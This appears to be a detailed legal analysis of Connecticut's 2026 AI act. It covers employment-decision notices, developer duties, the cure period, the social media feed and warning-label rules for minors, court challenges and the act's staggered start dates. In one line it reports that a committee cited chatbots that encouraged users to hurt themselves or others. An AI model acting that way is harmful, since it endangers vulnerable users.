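A developer must give the deployer "all information" the deployer needs for its notices. This duty applies only if the technology was advertised, configured, sold, licensed or contracted for use in employment decisions.

If a manager pastes résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best five candidates, the chatbot's output may well be a substantial factor in the hiring decision. The employer would then owe each applicant a notice explaining how the software will assess their data. But the chatbot's developer does not have to help write that explanation if it never offered the chatbot for hiring.

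King and Ray raise a related problem with products that companies do sell for hiring. The act has no list of information that developers must create, so it is unclear what happens if a developer lacks what an employer needs. A company that trained a model on past hiring decisions might know which data go in and which score comes out, but not why one applicant scored higher than another. The act requires an account of how the technology will assess personal data, but not reasons for each person's score, so a general description may be enough.

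An employer that builds its own ranking software is both developer and deployer. Someone who "intentionally and substantially modifies" a product also becomes a developer, so a consultant who retrains a vendor's model for a client could count as one.

The developers' duty and the employers' duties both begin on October 1, 2027. An employer that plans to make hiring decisions that day needs the developer's information in September, but the act does not entitle it to the information that early. The employer can set an earlier delivery date in its contract with the developer. This is especially useful for employers that sign a three-year software contract in December 2026, because the notice duty will apply for more than two years of the contract.

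### What employers must tell people

The act requires two kinds of disclosure. The first applies when someone interacts with the technology, for example in an automated video interview. The employer must make sure the person is told about the technology in plain language, unless its use would be obvious to a reasonable person. The disclosure does not have to be in writing. A page titled "Your interview with our AI system" probably makes the use of AI obvious, but a text message from "Emma in recruitment" does not. Workforce Bulletin advises employers to disclose the technology even where it seems obvious, until the state explains the exception.

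A chatbot is employment decision technology only if its output is a substantial factor in an employment decision. The duty therefore doesn't cover a bot that only tells applicants where to park, but it does cover one that also asks about their experience and screens out those without a degree. Some lawyers describe the duty too broadly. LexBlog (2026) says it applies whether or not the technology is a substantial factor in a decision, and Hinckley Allen's *Connecticut Employers* (2026) says people must be told when they are dealing with an AI chatbot.

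The second disclosure is a written notice to each employee or applicant before the decision. It must contain six items. The examples below are for a hotel company that ranks applicants for front-desk jobs.

| Required item | What the hotel company could write |
|---|---|
| The employer has deployed the technology | We use software to assess applications |
| Its purpose and the nature of the decision | It ranks applicants, and a manager uses the ranking to choose whom to interview |
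| Its trade name | The name under which the vendor sells the program |
| The categories of personal data and how the technology will assess them | Work history, languages and test answers, with more points for hotel experience |
| The sources of the data | Your application form and our online test |
| Contact information for the employer | The email address of the hiring office |

Workforce Bulletin's list of these items omits the sources of the data, so an employer that copied it would send an incomplete notice. Summaries based on the earlier bill include items that the act does not require. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026), for example, lists a statement about the right to opt out of data processing.

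The Connecticut General Assembly's Office of Legislative Research (OLR) introduces the six items with the words "If the decision is not adverse". The act has no such condition, which would make little sense in a notice given before the decision. The phrase is probably left over from the earlier bill, which required a separate explanation after an adverse decision.

The act does not set a minimum time between the notice and the decision. LexBlog says that giving notice before the decision lets people respond or ask questions while they still can, but an employer could send an automatic rejection one minute after the notice and still comply with the act's wording. It is also unclear whether one notice can cover several decisions. Relying on a general notice in the staff handbook for every later promotion is risky, because the notice has to describe the nature of "such employment-related decision",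 which suggests a particular decision or at least a particular kind.

Applicants who receive the notice cannot use the act to demand that a person review their application, and according to LexBlog they have no right to opt out or appeal. Davis Polk's *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI legislation addressing multiple AI applications and use cases* (2026) compares the act with rules in Colorado and California. Colorado requires an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome, and California requires a notice that covers the software's logic and the right to opt out. Connecticut requires more detail than either state before the decision, including the product's name, but nothing afterward. Both other states' rules start in January 2027, according to Holland & Knight, so an employer that hires in all three states will need a working notice system about nine months before Connecticut's date.

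### Trade secrets and contracts with developers

Developers and employers do not have to disclose trade secrets or other information that the law protects. If they withhold information on this basis, they must send a notice to the person who would otherwise have received it, stating that they are withholding it and why.

If a developer refused to tell the hotel company how many points its program gives for hotel experience, the developer would owe a notice to the company, not to the applicants. OLR, however, describes these notices as going only to employees and applicants. The company cannot disclose what it does not know, but it would be sensible to tell applicants that the developer withheld part of the answer. The act does not require anyone to check a trade secret claim in advance. A claim that the product's trade name is secret would be weak, since companies use trade names to sell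 their products.

A developer can also agree to take over an employer's notice duties. The contract must be binding and clearly state which duties the developer assumes. This arrangement suits online hiring platforms, where applicants already have accounts with the developer and the platform can show them a notice automatically.

Lawyers disagree about what happens if the developer then fails to send the notices. LexBlog says that employers "remain ultimately responsible". The Act's text suggests otherwise, because both disclosure duties apply to employers "except as provided in" the subsection on these contracts. That exception would have little purpose if the contract did not release the employer from its duty. But an employer could make this argument only after the Attorney General started asking questions, so it has good reason to require proof that the developer sent each notice.

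An employer can transfer the notice duties by contract only to a developer, and the contract does not transfer liability for discrimination. A staffing agency that uses another company's software could deliver notices for an employer, but the employer would keep the legal duty.

### Whether software already in use is exempt

Many employers already use software to screen applicants. The act does not state clearly whether they must give notices if they keep using it. Section 10, which covers the written notice, applies to a deployer who "deploys" the technology on or after October 1, 2027, and section 7 defines "deploy" as putting the technology "into use".

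The case for an exemption is that, in ordinary English, a company puts a program into use once, on the day it starts using it. On this reading, the hotel company deployed its program in March 2026, when the program went live, and owes no notices for as long as it keeps that program. The first item in the notice slightly supports this reading, because the employer must disclose that it "has deployed" the technology, which suggests that deployment is already complete. Lawmakers could also have written "uses" if they meant every use.

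**The case against.** Section 10 refers to deploying the technology "to generate any output" for a decision about an employee or applicant, not to deploying it in general. The hotel company deploys it for that purpose again every time it fills a job. OLR reads the section this way, describing it as covering a deployer who "uses" the technology from October 1, 2027.

The wording of the other two sections is less clear. The developers' duty covers technology that "is deployed" from that date, which can mean either that it is launched or that it is in use. The rule on interactions refers to deploying technology "intended to interact" with people and mentions no particular decision, so the argument for an exemption is strongest there. However, it would be odd if the hotel company had to describe its software in a written notice but could let the same software interview applicants without telling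 them.

An exemption would also have strange results. It would have no end date, so two people who applied for similar jobs in 2030 could have different rights because one employer bought its software in 2026 and the other in 2028. Employers would have a reason to adopt tools before October 2027 and then avoid replacing them. If lawmakers had wanted a permanent exemption, they would probably have written one explicitly.

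Software updates would make it hard to tell when a company has deployed a new technology. Vendors often change online software, sometimes without the customer's involvement. If the hotel company's vendor replaces the model behind the ranking in 2028, the company may have put a new technology into use even though its staff see the same screen. The act treats someone who substantially modifies a product as a developer, but it has no rule on when a modification counts as a new deployment.

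A separate bill from the same session, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026), has the same definition of "deploy" but does little to clarify it. According to Jackson Lewis (2026), the bill would have required a bias audit within one year before an employer deployed such software. That could equally mean a single audit before launch or a new audit every year the employer uses the software.

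Law firms and other advisers to employers show their views mainly through their choice of words, without arguing the point:

- According to Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*, the requirements apply to "uses" of the technology from October 1, 2027. Mintz refer to any deployer "using" it, and Djuric (2026), in *Connecticut*, to employers "using" it.
- Proskauer describe the developers' duty as covering technology "in use" on or after that date.
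- Ogletree Deakins explain "deploys" as "puts into use", but then describe the written notice as necessary before any decision that uses the technology from that date.
- Boudjalis, by contrast, says the notices apply to "newly deployed" technology, and Holland & Knight refer to "systems deployed on or after" the date.
- LexBlog switches between "deploy" and "use".

Most of them therefore write as if existing software counts, but some may have meant "use" only as a plainer word for "deploy". OLR's description carries more weight because lawmakers had it before the House voted, though it does not bind a court. Under section 1-2z of the Connecticut General Statutes, judges consider outside evidence such as OLR's analysis only if the statute's text is ambiguous or its plain meaning would be absurd or unworkable.

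The stronger reading is that the written notice applies to every covered use from October 1, 2027, regardless of when the employer bought the software. Following that reading is also safer, because adding six items to an application form costs little, while an employer that relied on an exemption and lost could face a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted each of 300 applicants as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1.5 million. The employer could argue that it had not acted wilfully because it had relied on a reasonable interpretation, but it would have to do so in court.

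### The 60-day cure period

For a violation that occurs on or before December 31, 2027, the Attorney General "may" send the company a notice of violation before suing, if the office determines that a cure is possible. The company then has 60 days after receiving the notice to cure the violation. If it does not, the Attorney General may sue.

The notice rules don't take effect until October 1, 2027, so the cure period covers only violations in their first three months. Workforce Bulletin describes the period as starting on October 1, 2026, which makes it seem five times as long.

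Several summaries also present the cure period as a right. Boudjalis and Hinckley Allen say the Attorney General "must" give the 60 days, and Workforce Bulletin says the office "will." Schwartz calls the period optional, and King and Ray leave it to the Attorney General's discretion, which is the normal meaning of "may." LexBlog warns that not every violation will receive a cure notice. From October 2027, the Attorney General could sue over a violation without sending one.

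The date of the violation determines whether the cure period is available, not the date of the Attorney General's notice:

| Violation | Company receives the notice | Last day to cure |
|---|---|---|
| December 15, 2027 | December 20, 2027 | February 18, 2028 |
| December 31, 2027 | May 1, 2028 | June 30, 2028 |
| January 5, 2028 | Any date | No cure period |

In the first case, 11 of the 60 days fall in December, 31 in January and 18 in February. For the violation on January 5, the Attorney General could still send a warning or agree to a settlement, but the act does not give the company 60 days to correct the problem.

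The act does not define "cure," and it is not obvious how an employer can cure a missing notice that the applicant should have received before the decision. If the job is still open, the employer could send the notice and reconsider the application. If someone else has already started work, the Attorney General could decide that a cure is impossible and sue at once, or could accept a corrected process for future applicants as a cure.

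### One employer's decisions before and after the date

The hotel company has ranked applicants with the same program since March 2026 and has never told them about it. On September 14, 2027, it rejects an applicant whom the program ranked low. The company owes her no notice under any reading of the act. She could still bring a discrimination complaint, and the company could not cite its use of the program as a defense.

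On November 9, it rejects another applicant in the same way. If existing software is exempt, the company has done nothing wrong. If every use counts, it has violated section 10, and the Attorney General may send a cure notice. If the company receives one on November 30, it has until January 29, 2028, to cure the violation.

On January 11, 2028, before those 60 days end, the company rejects a third applicant without a notice. This new violation has no cure period because it happened after December 31, 2027, so the Attorney General can sue over it immediately. The company still has time to correct what it did in November. An employer that receives a cure notice in late 2027 therefore has to correct its process by the end of the year, however many of the 60 days remain.

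| Decision | If existing software is exempt | If every use counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 14, 2027 | No notice due | No notice due |
| November 9, 2027 | No notice due | Notice due; cure period possible |
| January 11, 2028 | No notice due | Notice due; no cure period |
| January 11, 2028, with a program the company first used in December 2027 | Notice due; no cure period | Notice due; no cure period |

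If the program ranks an applicant on September 27 and the company rejects him on October 6, the company can argue that it owed him no notice, because Section 10 ties the October 1 start date to deploying the technology to generate an output. That argument fails if the company runs the ranking again on October 2 to include late applications.

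## January 1, 2028: social media feeds and minors

Section 39, on social media, is the last part of the act to take effect. The Office of Governor Ned Lamont named youth social media addiction first among the harms the law would address when it announced the act in June 2026, but the social media rules start 19 months after he signed it. They apply to both existing and new accounts, and platforms have no cure period. Separate state privacy rules with online safeguards for children began on July 1, 2026, according to Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General to Big Tech*.

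The section regulates covered platforms, which are sites and apps that recommend or rank users' posts as a significant part of their service. It has no minimum number of users, so a small forum with recommended posts has the same duties as Instagram. It exempts platforms that mainly help people sell goods and platforms that schools use under a student data contract. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) on House Bill 5037, the governor's bill that supplied the text of section 39, LinkedIn, which admits people aged 16 and over, asked for an exemption for career services. Lawmakers did not add one.

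### Which feeds the act restricts

A platform cannot use information about a user or the user's device to rank or recommend other people's posts unless it meets one of the act's conditions. To offer a fully personalized feed, the platform must either use "commercially reasonable and technically feasible methods" to determine that the user is an adult or obtain verifiable consent from a minor's parent or guardian.

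Without either, the platform can still show or rank posts in these ways:

- using information that has no lasting link to the user or device and does not concern the user's past activity;
- using privacy or accessibility settings, or technical information about the device;
- showing posts from accounts, pages or groups that the user follows and has expressly asked to see;
- delivering private messages;
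- answering a specific search;
- playing the next item in an existing series by the same author; and
- doing whatever section 39 itself requires.

If a 15-year-old's parents have not consented, the platform can still show her posts from the friends and the football club she follows, and results when she searches for guitar lessons. It can also show her a list of popular posts that is the same for everyone, because that list uses no information about her. It cannot fill her feed with guitar videos based on the three she watched yesterday. It also cannot charge her more or give her a worse service because of the restriction, unless that is necessary to comply.

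A platform that wants to keep personalized feeds for adults must try to determine the age of every user in Connecticut. The act does not name an acceptable method. TechNet, an industry group, testified in 2025 that age verification was not accurate enough for such a mandate. The Age Verification Providers Association replied in 2026 that face scans and digital IDs can check age without sending personal data to the platform.

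Platforms must delete the information they collect for an age check immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires them to keep it. They can presumably keep the result, since otherwise they would have to repeat the check at every visit.

### When the platform cannot determine a user's age

If a platform has used reasonable methods and still cannot tell whether someone is a minor, it "shall presume" that the person is not. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (OLR) writes that the platform "may" presume this, but the presumption is mandatory. The presumption ends once the platform has actual knowledge that the user is under 18.

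However, the presumption applies only to the subsection on feeds. The warning label and the default settings are in other subsections, with their own tests:

| User | Personalized feed | Warning label | Default settings for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform has reasonably determined that the user is an adult | Yes | No | No |
| Age still unknown after a reasonable check | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the user is in fact under 18 |
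| Known minor, no parental consent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Known minor, parent has consented | Yes, for one hour a day by default | Yes | Yes |

The second row creates a problem for platforms. Suppose a face scan estimates that a 16-year-old is between 15 and 21. The platform must presume that he is an adult when it chooses his feed. But the rules on notifications and default settings protect any "covered minor", which depends on the user's real age, not on what the platform knows. If the platform sends him a recommended video at 10 p.m., it violates those rules as written. A court might extend the presumption to avoid that result. Until one does, platforms would be safer applying the minors' settings to everyone of unknown age, though this would also restrict some adults.

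Platforms could also benefit from the presumption if their checks leave many ages unresolved, although each check still has to be reasonable. The Family Institute of Connecticut Action, which supported HB 5037, asked the committee to reverse the presumption, but the committee left it unchanged.

### Default settings and parents' controls

Platforms must give minors four default settings:

1. **Notifications.** The platform can send alerts about personalized recommendations only from 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. Eastern time. An alert that a friend has sent a message is probably outside the rule.
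2. **Time.** A minor can use the personalized parts of the platform for at most one hour a day.
3. **Contact.** Only users "connected" to the minor can see or answer the minor's posts, or exchange messages with the minor. The act does not define "connected", as Blake Stacey, who runs a nonprofit platform, told the committee.
4. **Sensitive content.** The minor cannot see content that the platform considers a breach of its own community standards.

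The time limit matters mainly after a parent has consented, because a known minor without consent has no personalized feed to limit. It apparently does not restrict time spent on searches, messages or posts from accounts the minor follows. The last setting, which hides content that breaks the platform's standards, may change little because platforms usually remove that content. It would hide less on platforms with looser standards.

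A verified parent can choose different notification hours, set a longer or shorter daily limit, and require the restricted contact mode. The act gives parents no equivalent control over sensitive content. It also does not make clear whether they can turn off the contact restriction or whether minors can change any of the settings themselves.

### The warning label

The label states that the Surgeon General has linked social media to significant mental health harms and that social media "has not been proven safe for young users". The text must be black on a white background with a black border.

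When a user first opens the platform each day, the label must cover at least 75% of the screen for at least 30 seconds, and the user cannot dismiss it. After three hours of use that day, and after each further hour, a smaller version must cover at least 25% of the screen for 10 seconds or until the user clicks an "X". A teenager who spends five hours on an app would see the large label once and the small one three times. If she dismissed none of the small ones, the labels would be on screen for at least a minute in total.

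Platforms must show the warning label to everyone except people they have "reasonably determined" to be adults, although OLR's summary describes the warnings as being for minors. An adult whose age check failed would therefore get a personalized feed and a daily 30-second warning.

### House Bill 5037 and its 2025 predecessor

The January 1, 2028 date was already in HB 5037, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Promoting the Safety of Minors on Social Media Platforms* (2026), before section 39 became part of the act. The legislature referred HB 5037 to the General Law Committee on February 5, 2026, more than ten weeks before the Senate merged the bill's text into SB 5. The committee approved it 20 to 0 on March 11, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026).

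The two texts, which OLR calls identical, differ in two small ways that don't change any duty or date. Section 39 rewords the exception for posts that a user has asked to see, and it refers to a violation of "any provision of" the listed subsections, where HB 5037 has only "a violation of" them.

HB 5037 was itself a revision of House Bill 6857, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Attorney General's Recommendations Regarding Social Media and Minors* (2025). The House passed that bill 121 to 26, as RealClearPolicy's *Algorithmic Outrage Meets Constitutional Law* (2025) reported, but the Senate never voted on it. The start date moved twice between the first version and the act:

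| | HB 6857 as introduced | HB 6857 in committee | HB 6857 as the House passed it | HB 5037 and section 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | July 1, 2026 | July 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| First report due | March 1, 2027 | March 1, 2027 | March 1, 2027 | March 1, 2028 |
| Months of the reported year with the rules in force | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Notification hours | 6 a.m. to midnight | 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. | 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. | 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. |
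| Warning label | No | No | No | Yes |
| Limits on strangers' messages and sensitive content | No | No | No | Yes |
| Enforcement only by the Attorney General | Yes | No | No | No |

The committee tightened the bill's defaults, including the notification hours, to match settings that TikTok had recently introduced, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025).

### A first report on a year without rules

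By March 1, 2028, each platform must publish four kinds of figures for "the preceding calendar year":

- its number of users in Connecticut;
- the share for whom it obtained a parent's consent;
- the shares with and without the default settings; and
- average daily use by age and hour of day.

The preceding year is 2027, when no platform had to ask for consent or apply the settings.

The history of HB 6857 suggests a drafting oversight. Under the bill as introduced, the first report would have covered 2026 and included six months of useful data. The House then delayed the start date by six months but left the reporting deadline unchanged in the text it passed, which the Connecticut General Assembly reprinted in May 2025. HB 5037 moved both dates by exactly one year, so the gap between them remained. Even if lawmakers wanted baseline figures from before the rules began, that would not explain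 why the report has to cover consents and settings that did not yet exist.

For the 2027 figures, a platform can easily count its users and report that it obtained no consents under section 39. Average use by age and hour is harder to report because it depends on records from throughout 2027. For a complete set, a platform would have to start keeping those records on January 1, 2027, a year before the section takes effect.

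Platforms may also be barred from using age-check information to produce the age breakdown they must report each year. They cannot use that information "for any other purpose", except to comply with "any other law", and the reporting duty is arguably not another law because it is in the same section as this restriction. Platforms could avoid the conflict by using the birth dates that people enter when they sign up.

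The Attorney General must prescribe the form of the report. If the office waits until section 39 takes effect to do so, platforms will have at most 60 days to complete the form. The office could solve much of the problem by accepting "not applicable" for 2027. The first report covering a full year under the rules is due by March 1, 2029.

### Whether parents and users can sue

Section 39 makes violations unfair trade practices but does not reserve enforcement to the Attorney General. The 2025 bill, HB 6857, was to be "enforced exclusively by the Attorney General" when it was introduced. The committee deleted that clause, and its version, which the General Assembly printed on March 31, 2025, has the short enforcement provision that lawmakers later carried into section 39.

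The committee's report describes this as a "small change" meant to let the Attorney General and the Commissioner of Consumer Protection share enforcement, so the committee seems to have wanted a second public enforcer, not private lawsuits. But deleting the clause also left CUTPA's ordinary right to sue in place.

The better reading is that private suits are possible. OLR told lawmakers, in its analyses of HB 5037 and of the final text, that CUTPA "also allows individuals to sue". But the Family Institute asked the committee to add a private right of action, apparently believing that the bill had none. One supporter's belief is weak evidence, and a court would probably consider neither source, because section 39 is clearly worded, especially beside the four sections of the act that expressly exclude private suits.

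Few people could use that right, because most platforms are free and CUTPA requires a loss of money or property. A parent whose child lost sleep using a free app would probably have no claim. A parent who paid $10 a month for an ad-free version might have one, if the app gave the child a personalized feed without consent. That claim is worth $120 a year, too little for most lawyers to take the case, but a class of 50,000 subscribers could seek $6 million for each year.

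The commissioner's role is less uncertain. In its *OFA Fiscal Note* (2026) on HB 5037, the Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis expected the Department of Consumer Protection to investigate violations with its existing staff and budget.

### Court rulings on similar laws

No lawsuit against section 39 is known as of early December 2026, but that does not mean the industry accepts it. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and TikTok, opposed the 2025 bill in *Letter of Opposition* (Bos, 2025) and testified against HB 5037. The group often sues shortly before a law takes effect. It challenged Virginia's law on November 17, 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law*, 2025), 45 days before the law took effect.

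*Connecticut considers legislation to restrict 'addictive' social media* (Swift, 2026) reported after the February hearing that Connecticut was following California and New York. Both states are now defending their laws in court. New York's SAFE for Kids Act gives parents a say over personalized feeds and overnight alerts, and its rules begin on January 25, 2027. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) reports that NetChoice has asked a federal judge to stop them. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports a suit against Vermont as well. The New York and Vermont cases matter most for Connecticut because all three states are in the Second Circuit, and a ruling by that appeals court would bind federal trial judges in Connecticut.

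NetChoice mainly argues that ranking posts is a form of editing, which the First Amendment protects. In its case against South Carolina, it argues that the state's law controls how services "select, rank, recommend, and display speech", according to Baird Holm's *NetChoice Continues Challenges Against State Social Media Design Laws*. It also argues that age checks burden adults who want to read lawful posts. The Information Technology Industry Council testified in Connecticut that algorithms help keep unsuitable content away from teenagers.

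Supporters reply that section 39 regulates a product feature and leaves all content available. Attorney General Tong argued in 2025 that young people could still find and follow any community they liked. The exceptions for searches and followed accounts support this argument. Tong also said that lawsuits against other states' child protection laws did not focus on addictive algorithms, but the New York case now does.

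Appeals courts have recently been more favorable to the states than trial judges have:

- In California, the Ninth Circuit held that a challenge to the state's feed rules was likely to fail. That is the state Attorney General's account of the ruling, in Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*.
- The Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in June 2026, a decision that Masnick and Gellis's site Techdirt criticized as the product of a moral panic. A trial judge had blocked Ohio's law in April 2025.
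- The Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce its limits on children's use of social media, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*.
- In Virginia, a trial judge blocked a one-hour default limit for users under 16 on February 27, 2026, as Kalau (2026), in *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*, reported. The ruling is preliminary.
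- In Nebraska, a trial judge blocked age verification and parental consent rules but kept a requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

The Ohio and Florida rulings help Connecticut because the laws in those cases control whether children can have accounts at all, while section 39 mainly controls what the platform recommends to them. The Virginia ruling is the clearest sign that Connecticut's one-hour limit may be vulnerable. The state could answer that its limit covers only personalized feeds, while Virginia's covered social media use in general.

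The Supreme Court has not settled whether such laws are constitutional. In August 2025 it let Mississippi enforce an age verification law while a lawsuit over it continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was "likely unconstitutional" (Totenberg and Ononye, 2025). Bluesky and Nextdoor then said they would block users in Mississippi. Smaller platforms could do the same in Connecticut, since section 39 does not exempt them.

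**Warning labels.** The label may be harder to defend than the feed rules. A court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. NetChoice sued New York over its label on November 13, 2026, and *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) presents the case as a fight against "state-scripted" messages. *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that California's label has faced a lawsuit since October. A case against Minnesota's label is also under way.

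Governments generally have more freedom to require businesses to display facts that nobody seriously disputes, so the disagreement is partly about the science. In the Minnesota case, NetChoice calls the effect of social media on mental health "highly controversial", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026). Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported that NetChoice also argues the state could run its own information campaigns, and objects to making adults see the warning. CT Voices for Children, which supported Connecticut's label, compared it to the requirements placed on tobacco companies in 1965.

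Platforms can omit Connecticut's label for anyone they have reasonably determined to be over 17, which avoids part of the objection about adults. But the label's size makes it more vulnerable, because a notice that fills three-quarters of the screen for 30 seconds and cannot be closed interrupts a platform's own speech far more than a line of text on a login page. As in Nebraska, a judge could block one part of section 39, such as the label, and let the rest take effect.

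## Why the legislature staggered the dates

The act gives no reason for any of its dates. Lawmakers, the governor's office and the Attorney General said publicly why they wanted the bill, but none of them explained in their published statements why one duty starts in October 2026 and another in January 2028.

Six explanations are plausible, but none fits every date. The best-supported one is that lawmakers reused text or lead times from earlier bills, which explains the social media date and may explain the date of the employment notices. The October 1 default probably explains the date for much of the largest group of sections.

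### What people said about timing

The Connecticut General Assembly's report on the General Law Committee's work, dated March 29, 2026, gives reasons for most parts of the bill but none for the dates. For example, it cites chatbots that encouraged users to hurt themselves or others as a reason to regulate chatbots, but it doesn't explain why regulation should begin on January 1, 2027. The Assembly's report on the Judiciary Committee's vote only refers readers to the earlier report.

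On March 16, Senator Maroney said, "Real harms are happening to Connecticut residents right now" (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *General Law Committee Advances Bills to Strengthen Consumer Privacy and Online Safety*, 2026). On the day of the Senate vote, *Senator Maroney Leads Passage of Bill to Protect Residents from AI Harms* (Connecticut Senate Democrats, 2026) called the chatbot rules "especially urgent". Neither statement explains why those rules start more than eight months after the vote. Maroney and Representative Hubert Delany also gave no reason for the dates in *AI Caucus Applauds Senate and House Passage of C.A.R.T. Act* (Connecticut House Democrats, 2026).

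According to press accounts of the floor debates, lawmakers argued about whether a state should regulate AI at all and how the bill would affect businesses. Neither the news site CT Mirror's article on the Senate debate nor its article on the House debate (CT Mirror, 2026) mentions an argument about start dates. Someone may have explained a date in a part of the debates that reporters left out.

Maroney told the Senate that "we want to hurry up but don't rush", according to Citizen Portal's *Senate passes sweeping online‑safety bill setting state rules for AI* (2026), an AI-generated summary. The remark is consistent with a gradual schedule, but he was contrasting responsible innovation with moving fast and breaking things.

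The clearest comment on a specific date came from the Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA), which criticized the bill. CBIA's *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* (2026) described the cure period for employment violations, which runs through the end of 2027, as "limited flexibility during initial implementation". That is a plausible purpose for the cutoff, but CBIA did not speak for the lawmakers who chose it.

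Witnesses at the hearing on March 4 were more direct about timing. Their requests concerned an earlier draft of the bill:

| Witness | Request or objection | What the act does |
|---|---|---|
| CBIA | Allow more time to comply | Starts employment notices on October 1, 2027 |
| Labor Department | Postpone the research hub, for lack of resources | Has no hub; orders a university study by January 1, 2027 |
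| Labor Department | Discuss the start date for telling benefit claimants about the AI Academy | Starts that duty on January 1, 2027 |
| Connecticut Association of Health Plans | Postpone the sharing of health data | Lets the Comptroller share data for a competition, but does not require it |
| New England Connectivity and Telecommunications Association | Add a cure period to the employment rules | Allows one for violations through December 31, 2027 |
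| Chamber of Progress, a technology group | Watermarking rules are premature | Starts a narrower duty on October 1, 2026 |
| Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Pause the bill | Became law |

The committee revised the bill between the hearing and its March 16 vote, and wrote in its report that the new text reflected feedback from "various stakeholders". It did not specify which feedback, so it is unclear whether any of these requests changed a date.

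### October 1 as the default

Fifteen of the act's 39 sections start on October 1, 2026, the date state law would have set by default. They cover subjects as different as AI subscriptions, whistleblowers, layoff notices and the state's own software. It is hard to think of a policy reason for starting all of these on the same day, which suggests that the legislature used the default where it had no particular reason to choose another date.

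The default date does not explain the dates of the other 24 sections, or why employers owe no notices until October 1, 2027, under sections that became law a year earlier. But October 1, 2027, is exactly one year after the default date, so the drafters may have started from the default and added a year.

### More time for harder duties

Lawmakers may have given companies more time where the work was harder. The trade publication PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* suggests this pattern, describing the later dates as applying to the "most technically demanding requirements" for chatbots and employment software. The table shows how long companies had from the governor's approval on May 27, 2026:

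| Duty | Days to prepare | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| No AI defense to discrimination claims | 127 | None |
| Layoff disclosure | 127 | One added statement |
| AI subscriptions | 127 | A new notice and a record of each customer's acceptance |
| Provenance data | 127 | Changes to the software that makes images, audio and video |
| Anonymous channel at large frontier developers | 219 | A new reporting system |
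| AI companions | 219 | Crisis detection and protections for minors |
| Employment notices | 492 | Information from developers and new notices |
| Social media | 584 | Age checks, parental consent and new default settings |

The first and last entries in the table fit this explanation. A rule that only removes a defense needs no preparation, while a platform that wants to keep personalized feeds has to check the age of every user in the state. CCIA (2026) warned in February that parts of House Bill 5037, the source of the social media rules, could be "difficult to implement".

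Section 2 is better evidence because its own dates differ. From October 1, frontier developers could not punish whistleblowers and had to inform staff of their rights. Large developers have another 92 days to build the anonymous channel, the only part that needs a new system. The drafters had to write that deadline separately, so they probably considered the work needed to build the channel.

The provenance duty fits this explanation least well. Providers had 127 days to change how their systems produce files and make the embedded data difficult to remove. Employers have almost four times as long to prepare a six-item notice. The Chamber of Progress had told the committee that watermarking technology was still evolving, and the file copy of April 2 gave developers until October 1, 2027. If lawmakers had set dates by technical difficulty alone, they would have had good reason to keep the 2027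 date.

However, the final duty is easier to meet than the one it replaced. It applies only to generators with more than one million monthly users, whose makers are more likely to have engineers available, and it refers them to an existing industry standard. It also requires only what is "commercially and technically reasonable". A provider that needed until December to rebuild its system could argue that finishing by October was not reasonable, so the wording works a little like a flexible start date. The employment notice has no similar qualification, so an employer that fails to send it before the decision has not complied.

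Lawmakers lightened the provenance duty and moved up its start date in the same rewrite, which fits this explanation. But they may have moved the date by accident, if the drafters replaced the old section without carrying over its one-year postponement. Nothing in the published record shows whether anyone intended the earlier date.

The time that organizations need to prepare probably influenced some of the dates, but the drafters did not allow for it consistently. Large technology companies can change a product quickly, while a nursing home that screens applicants with purchased software depends on its supplier for the information. That difference would explain why the employment notices start so late. But small sellers had only 127 days to prepare for the subscription rule, which requires them to notify customers and collect their written acceptance.

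### Dates that came with earlier bills

Senate Amendment A combined several bills late in the session. On the morning of the Senate vote, Maroney told CT Mirror that there was not much time left and "we're trying to combine where we can". He was explaining the bill's structure, but combining bills could also have produced the staggered dates without anyone designing the schedule as a whole.

Drafters seem to have copied Section 39, on social media, without reconsidering its timing. Its start date of January 1, 2028, comes from House Bill 5037, as does its mistaken requirement to report on 2027, when the rules will not yet apply. Senators also had little time to notice such problems. Rob Sampson, a Republican who voted against the bill, complained during the debate that this was the third or fourth replacement text in about 24 hours.

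Lawmakers copied the date into the act from House Bill 5037, where it was probably adapted from the 2025 proposal. When they revived that proposal a year later, they moved its start date by exactly one year, so platforms would get about as much time as before.

The employment rules show the same one-year delay. The main duties in the Senate's 2025 AI bill would have begun in October 2026, and the employment notices in the act begin in October 2027. This is consistent with the legislature adding a year to the 2025 timetable, but it is weaker evidence than the social media date because the 2025 duties were much broader and the act does not reuse their text.

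The explanation does not cover every merged provision. CT Mirror reported that the final bill included employment provisions from the Labor and Public Employees Committee. Those provisions cannot be the source of the October 2027 date, because the General Law Committee's file copy already included it. CT Mirror also traced the regulatory sandbox plan to Senate Bill 86, one of the governor's proposals, but it is unconfirmed whether that bill had the same July 1, 2027 date.

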